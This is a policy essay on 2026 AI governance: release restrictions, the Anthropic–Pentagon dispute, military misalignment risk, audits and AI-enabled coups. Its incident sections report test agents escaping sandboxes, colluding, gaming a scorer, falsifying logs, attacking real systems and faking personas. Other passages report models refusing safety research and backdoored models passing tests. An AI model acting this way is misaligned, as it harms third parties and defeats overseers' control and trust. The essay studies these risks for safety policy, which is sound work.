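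The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later explained, in a statement summarised by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had uncovered a few minor, known flaws, which other models on sale could also find. Outside testers and government teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new models.

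If Anthropic's account is right, the withdrawal prevented little misuse, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Officials may also have feared that a narrow method would lead to a broader one, and they could not publish the details without helping attackers. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Access began to return the next day. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

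The withdrawal showed one advantage of closed models, since a single letter took two of them off the market within hours. That speed also alarmed customers abroad. Four days after the models went offline, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which no government can switch off. Customers who had lost Fable 5 could still buy better American models than GLM-5.2, so the immediate loss of business was probably small, but the damage to trust may last longer. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis from India, treats the American limits as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning whether a country can count on technology that another government controls.

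### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports this suspicion and calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this showed Anthropic was not a special case.

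Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. The delay gave officials and selected partners time to examine the model's hacking ability, so it served the same goal as the June order. It cost OpenAI nearly two weeks of sales. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could do greater harm by slowing American innovation and helping Chinese companies sell their models abroad. Twelve days is too short to test that prediction. Repeated or unpredictable delays would do more damage, since customers could not plan around them.

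### The White House accord

By September the main worry had shifted from criminals to the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In a poll cited by The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

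On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor checks the controls, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open making the measures law later.

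The accord does more than the June order to keep AI controllable, because it covers training as well as release. It barely reduces the strategic lead, because it makes no company wait, but for the same reason it may change little. The companies hire their own auditors, and the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that finds a serious fault in a valuable model will still have to decide for itself whether to stop. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praises the companies for accepting responsibility.

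### Is this licensing?

Officially, the United States does not license AI models. By its own terms, the June order does not authorise a licensing requirement. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post that rejected model oversight as "government overreach". In July a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but two people familiar with the matter told the same reporters that it was choosing who got early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

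Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the system is licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June. Its author had already called the order a licensing system in disguise when Trump signed it, before Commerce acted against Anthropic. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published the voluntary framework it reportedly finished in August. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with allied governments.

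A licence is permission that a company needs before it acts, with a penalty for acting without it. The events of June and July fit that description well. Two weeks after a competitor had lost two models, OpenAI waited for approval. The later evidence is less clear, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two more models in September under a secret framework, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials cleared them or barely reviewed them. The administration is right about the formal law, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic would be reckless to treat a government request as optional.

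Informal licensing creates problems that a public system could avoid. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which a president secretly gives one political party's committee early access to a model and denies it to the other. The James Madison Institute fears that officials who can block a company's revenue could demand control over what its models say. Neither offers evidence that such abuses have happened, but secrecy would make that evidence hard to find. Without published rules, a company also has little basis for appealing a decision it thinks is unfair.

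### Bills in Congress and the power to block a release

The government would need a law to have clear power to block releases. Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory approval system that no statute authorizes. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

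Amodei argues for a stronger law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and that Mythos showed one of them was now real. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators test before allowing them to carry passengers. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block models with unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism.

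Much would depend on how strong the government's evidence had to be. A high standard of proof would protect companies from arbitrary decisions and make testing less likely to erode the lead. But it would also prevent officials from stopping a model that was probably dangerous while they gathered better evidence.

Opponents worry that any such power would slow the United States while China carries on. Another article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that regulating AI at home gives China the lead. How much the power would set American companies back depends on how it is designed. If every release waited a month for tests, American products would always come out a month later than they otherwise would, but the delay would not grow with each new model unless companies needed the sales from one to fund the next. A system that left companies guessing for months would set them back much more.

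The power to block releases would also leave some dangers unaddressed. Several of the incidents behind the accord happened during testing, before any release that a regulator could have stopped. American law also would not keep criminals from downloading a Chinese equivalent. If Commerce had permanently kept Mythos 5 off the market, anyone could still have had a model with similar hacking skill about five months later, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. A block therefore helps against misuse mainly by giving defenders time to fix security flaws. If a model is misaligned, there is reason to keep it off the market until engineers have fixed the problem, regardless of what Chinese developers have published.

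## When armed forces and intelligence agencies want fewer safeguards

A government that can keep a dangerous model off the market may still want to use the model itself. Military hackers look for the same software flaws as criminals, so a model that refuses to help attack a power grid will hinder both. Whether a military attack counts as misuse depends on who has the right to decide. In 2026 a dispute between the American government and Anthropic over that question reached two federal courts.

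### How Anthropic treated a government customer

Developers sometimes apply different safeguards to different customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has the usual safety training and monitoring, and customers must accept a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic had already accepted that a military cyberattack could be legitimate.

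Safeguards meant for the public can also obstruct officials. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work. This exception for a known customer solved the problem without weakening the safeguards for everyone else.

### Should the state be exempt?

Supporters of a full exemption start with legal authority. Soldiers may lawfully do things that civilians may not, such as destroying a radar station. Legislatures, courts and military lawyers already set the limits on what soldiers do, so a company that adds its own is overruling them. Voters can also remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the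 department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues on more practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders cannot plan with confidence if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Rivals may face no such limits, because Chinese companies would probably find it hard to refuse their army.

One objection is that "lawful" can cover too much when technology changes faster than the law. An agency may hold millions of records about citizens that its staff never had time to read, and AI can read all of them. Voters cannot punish surveillance they never hear about, and a government that watches its critics closely may become harder to vote out. Defenders of the exemption can reply that Congress should change the law, since the next supplier may set no limits at all. A contract is a poor substitute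 for a statute, but it may be the only limit on a particular use until Congress acts.

China's lack of limits is a good reason to develop military AI, but it does not make an unreliable weapon any safer to use, and a drone that attacks its own side gives an army no advantage.

A third objection is that a model without safeguards might leak. This matters less if the weights are stolen, because a thief can often remove a model's refusals anyway. A hijacked account is more worrying, because the intruder could use a permissive military version at once, and a monitor like the one on Claude Gov would not stop them. The damage would depend on how far the military model was ahead of those that criminals could already download.

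### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told officials that Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also told them that Anthropic thought existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

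In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, keeping the bans would have barely restricted the department. But people disagree about what counts as mass surveillance or enough human involvement, so whoever interprets those terms decides the hard cases.

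Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions only if officials called the company in real time. Officers would understandably reject that, since a commander facing a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts, the operation was the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

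### The blacklisting

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

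Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a risk. The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

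The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
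| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful and set aside | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which she had already suspended in the spring. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But according to undisputed evidence, the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see how the Pentagon was using it. Anthropic's own two bans existed only in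 the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its argument rested only on its distrust of the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose such broad penalties for criticism.

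The appeals court in Washington viewed updates differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The company's good intentions did not matter under the 2018 law, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

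Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion and had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing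 in mid-November.

Anthropic therefore remains shut out of Pentagon systems but can work with other agencies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was also beginning to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". But OpenAI and Google have models that are nearly as good, so the immediate loss to the American lead is probably small.

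The effect on other suppliers could matter more. A company that knows its model is unfit for some military task should tell the Pentagon, but it may now worry about the consequences. The government can reply that suppliers are free to warn of dangers as long as they don't claim a veto. A rule that protected warnings but left the final decision to officials would address much of the concern on both sides. But the distinction between a warning and a veto is less reassuring if Lin is right that officials punished Anthropic for speaking out.

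Both sides were also worried about how opaque Claude is. Anthropic feared that Claude would make a lethal mistake, and the Pentagon feared that a new version would refuse an order or fail in battle. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" while the appeals court was considering the case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Replacing Anthropic does not solve this problem, because its competitors' models are just as opaque.

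### Systems trained to win battles

The Pentagon has decided to accept some of this risk. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes in *Off Target*, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Accepting the risk may be reasonable for software that sorts maintenance records, where an error does little harm and somebody will probably notice it, but it is much harder to defend for a system that recommends when to attack.

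CNAS warns that a system trained for tactical success may learn to disregard escalation, for the same reason the coin-seeking agent learned to go right. Suppose engineers train a planning system on simulated battles and reward it for destroying enemy forces and protecting its own. In every simulation, the war has already begun, so striking first never causes one. The system performs very well in tests. Officers then use it during a standoff at sea, and it recommends destroying the other side's radar, which is good tactical advice but could start a war.

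Wartime conditions may also make misalignment more likely to appear. Battles produce situations that training didn't cover, and enemies try to confuse the system. Developers usually train models to be honest and to avoid harm, while armed forces need them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and sometimes help to kill. A military model must do these things only when authorised, which is harder to teach than a simple prohibition. Stories about military AI turning on its makers could add to the risk, since there is evidence that examples of misbehaving AI in training data encourage misalignment.

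Testing catches only some of these problems. Anthropic once trained models to misbehave only in response to a specific trigger, and the models passed standard safety tests. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time in some misalignment evaluations, up from less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

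CNAS acknowledges that little research exists on whether military settings make models misbehave more, and that the worst misconduct so far has appeared in contrived experiments. But it expects commanders to face growing pressure to give capable systems more data and authority. It recommends exercises in which testers assume that a model is working against its operators and check whether the safeguards would contain it. It also advises agencies doing sensitive work to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and a hidden fault in one model cannot affect every system.

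### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the trouble starts before testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that engineers can judge whether a system is safe enough only after society has decided how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb, developed this approach during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought a democracy should let technical experts estimate a risk but have the public's representatives decide whether to accept it.

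Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. These groups cite a race with China to justify rapid adoption, and they use terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do. The armed forces then acquire systems that would fail their established standards and that have weaknesses an enemy can exploit. A policy meant to keep the United States ahead of China could therefore put the United States at a disadvantage.

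On Starr's principle, neither side in the Anthropic dispute should have made the final decision. Anthropic could estimate how often Claude would choose a wrong target, but elected representatives would decide what error rate was acceptable. Congress has taken a step in this direction with the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI.

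Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. On their view, an army should not adopt a system just because it makes fewer mistakes than people. Scale is another reason for caution, since a system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of analysts identifies 20 targets a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which is one mistake a day. An AI system that identifies 500 a day and gets 1 per cent wrong makes five. An army that compared only the error rates would miss this increase.

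Human performance still matters because a commander has to choose between an AI system and the people who would otherwise do the job, and keeping a worse method also gets people killed. Starr's limit was for nuclear power, whereas delay in war can also be deadly. The case against lower standards is strongest for systems whose failures could spread widely or start a conflict, because moving quickly cannot make up for that damage.

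### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with simulated crises give some idea of how general-purpose models handle escalation. The newest study, *AI Arms and Influence*, reports on 21 nuclear crisis games between AI models. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none surrendered or made real concessions, even when losing badly.

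GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A military tester who ran only the open-ended games would have formed a misleading impression of the model.

An earlier experiment used a wider range of situations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulated worlds of eight countries, with one model controlling all eight in each world. Over 14 turns, the countries could negotiate, trade, build up their forces or attack. All five models showed some escalation, which was hard to predict, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

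These results do not show what a model would do as an adviser to a real government. The models in the earlier experiment are long out of date, and a model may take more risks if it recognises that it is playing a game. The rules of a crisis game can also encourage aggression by rewarding players for gaining territory. Human staff would normally review a model's advice, although officers with only minutes to decide might not do so carefully. Armed forces could get more relevant evidence by testing the models they plan to use, with realistic instructions and varied deadlines, and having their own officers play the same games for comparison.

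## Where preventing misuse and keeping AI controllable pull apart

An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers unprompted does the same damage as one sent by a criminal, but the remedy is different. Police can arrest the criminal, and the developer can close the criminal's account. If nobody ordered the attack, the developer has to work out why its model attacked and prevent it from doing so again. In July 2026, agents attacked real targets during two series of tests meant to measure the models' hacking ability.

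### Two tests that reached real targets

Early that month OpenAI was testing several models, including a research model it never planned to release, as agents in closed test environments without the safeguards that protect the public versions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), without being told to, the agents got round the barriers, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that may have been impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They went on for days after finding the answers, on the false assumption that the scorer would check how they had got them.

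Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Later in July the UK AI Security Institute asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and had the developers' hacking filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of those actions taken by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer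 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior" for such conduct, in which an agent carries out a request in a way that nobody wanted.

The British testers share some of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But in other runs it had everything it needed and still went out of bounds. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Operator error played a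 larger part in the four earlier break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Testers remove safeguards to learn what a model could do for a criminal who had bypassed them. But some of those safeguards also restrain a misaligned agent, so a test meant to prevent misuse can leave one free to do harm. When OpenAI reran its test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

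The obvious remedy is better containment and live monitoring. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The British institute now requires testers to justify internet access. But tests without internet access are less realistic, because real hackers have it, and they may make a model look less dangerous than it is.

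### How could a victim tell an accident from an attack?

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but not who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) leaves open whether the intruder was using a commercial or an open-weight model, and mentions a report to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. OpenAI connected its own test to the breach the same day and announced this on 21 July. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's employees didn't know for several days what their models were doing.

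If the victim were a defence ministry and the agents came from a rival state's military laboratory, the ministry might try to tell whether the intrusion was an accident by looking at what the agents were after. OpenAI's agents were after clues about a test scorer, which a spy would be unlikely to steal. But they also collected passwords and spread through internal systems, as a spy would, and a spy could deliberately leave signs of an accident.

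The best evidence is the record of the agents' reasoning and actions, which the laboratory holds and could edit. Even an honest laboratory might hand over a false record, because the agents themselves can falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts, apparently to trick the scorer rather than to mislead people.

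A denial is only weak evidence of an accident, as a calculation with invented numbers suggests. Suppose the ministry puts the probability that such an intrusion is an accident at 20 per cent. Suppose also that a government whose laboratory had an accident always says so, and that a government that ordered an attack claims an accident 80 per cent of the time. The claim should then raise the ministry's estimate only to about 24 per cent. Now suppose 60 per cent of innocent governments would open the laboratory's records to foreign inspectors, but only 5 per cent of guilty ones would. Opening the records would raise the estimate from 20 to 75 per cent. Refusing would lower it to about 10 per cent, although an innocent government may have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a weapons laboratory.

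A channel for warning a rival about incidents would let a government speak before the victim decides who is to blame. This matters because retaliation may deter a government that ordered an attack, but after an accident it can at most punish carelessness. The victim may then end up in a conflict with a state that did not intend one.

### Obedience and refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests because a model that does whatever its user asks will help criminals. A model that acts on its own judgement may refuse a criminal's request, but it may also resist engineers' attempts to correct it, because if its goals are slightly wrong, it will tend to evaluate the correction as a mistake. People therefore have to be able to overrule models to keep them controllable.

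One compromise is to let a model openly decline a task but forbid it to lie, sabotage the work or resist being stopped or retrained by the people responsible for it. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, takes roughly this approach. The table compares this compromise with the two simpler designs.

| Situation | Model that always obeys | Model that follows its own judgement | Model that may decline but accepts correction |
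| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal wants help attacking a hospital | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| An engineer retrains the model to remove a fault | Accepts | May resist | Accepts |
| A security team wants help analysing an attacker's code | Helps | May refuse | May refuse |
| The developer's leaders retrain the model to drop its refusals, then order a crime | Helps | May resist | Accepts the retraining, then helps |

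The compromise handles the first two situations well. Hugging Face ran into the third. Its staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct what the intruders had done, which meant submitting thousands of real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, but the safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the permissive Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. Safeguards against misuse had hindered people dealing with misaligned agents. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but it did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

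Developers could also vet security teams in advance and give them a less restricted version, as Anthropic did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This helps organisations that expect to be attacked and apply in time, but a small firm that suddenly discovers an intruder probably won't have applied. A vetted account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one.

A different problem arises when a model refuses work meant to correct AI models. AI does a growing share of AI research, including safety research. In tests as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety research, citing concerns about the direction of the work and about taking part in their own training. Nobody confirmed any sabotage. Open refusal is far better than sabotage because researchers can give the work to someone else, but they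 would have fewer alternatives if every good model refused the same work.

A model also has to distinguish authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Then another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the others from moving private data. Operators can hardly rely on a model that does this whenever it disapproves. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, but this won't help against an intruder who has stolen an authorised user's password.

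The last row of the table is the most troubling because if a model accepts correction from its developer, the developer's leaders can remove any refusal that stands in their way. Publishing the rules on what a model will refuse makes such a change easier to notice, since users can test the model against the rules and employees can see when an order breaks them. But the published rules may not apply to a separate version that only a few officials use, and finding that out requires letting an outsider inspect the laboratory.

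### Secrecy and scrutiny

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. A description of how a model gets past its monitors could help a thief misuse the model, and a description of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival catch up. But outsiders need the same descriptions to judge whether the company has its models under control.

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic illustrate both sides. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section* of Anthropic's risk report assessed the company's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"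 and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

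That reason is plausible, because a working method for doubling the pace of research would be worth more to a rival than most things a spy could steal. But the rate of progress is what a government most needs to know when it decides how long tests should take. A company could also give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and an outsider who sees only the redacted version could not tell the difference.

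Auditors cleared to see everything are a partial answer. The company removes what is dangerous to publish, and the auditors say whether the removals matter. METR has worked in roughly this way for some time. In March, it had an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report when reviewing it (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust the auditors' judgment, which is better than relying on the company's.

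Outside auditors may add little risk of a leak. If 500 employees can already see a secret, letting in ten auditors increases the number of people who can see it by 2 per cent. In a closed project with 50 staff, ten auditors would increase it by 20 per cent. The objection to outside review is therefore most reasonable for small, closed projects, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

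Access is a harder limit. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. They concentrated on one week in July and did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to fix the problems. Yet some of the most useful warnings came before that week. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

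Reviewers who depend on an invitation will find it hard to insist on seeing such things. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported, METR proposed that companies log every serious case of agent misbehaviour and let independent investigators examine the causes of the worst ones. A law could give investigators the right to do this, as many countries' laws do for air crashes. The auditors in the White House accord have no such right, since each company chooses its own auditors.

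### One national project

Some people would solve the security problem by moving all frontier development into a single national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. The government would then have fewer places to guard. If each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing its best model to thieves, the chance that at least one loses its model is 41 per cent. A single project would be worse for the country only if its own risk were higher than that, or about four times each company's. But it would attract the best spies and have more to lose. The project could also spend longer on safety tests, because no domestic competitor could overtake it in the meantime.

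But competitors find faults in each other's models. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, found the way round Fable 5's safeguards in June. The public first heard about the July break-in from Hugging Face, an independent company, five days before OpenAI came forward. If a national project's agents had broken into another part of the same classified network, officials might have kept the break-in secret, even from engineers who could have learned from it. Under a national project, armed forces would also lose the second, independent supplier that CNAS recommends.

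Then there is the question of who controls the project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, and enough of them could stop it by refusing. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this check:

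- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a general replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** People inside an AI project build systems that pass every security test but later act for them, for example after an army has installed them in its robots.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and build up power until they can take over.

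All three are misuse by the people in charge. Success at keeping AI controllable makes the first and third easier, because a leader planning a coup would want a model that reliably follows orders. Secret loyalty is different because, to everyone except the plotters, a secretly loyal model looks just like a misaligned one. It behaves well in tests and then does something nobody else intended. Auditors who learn to find hidden aims would help against both problems.

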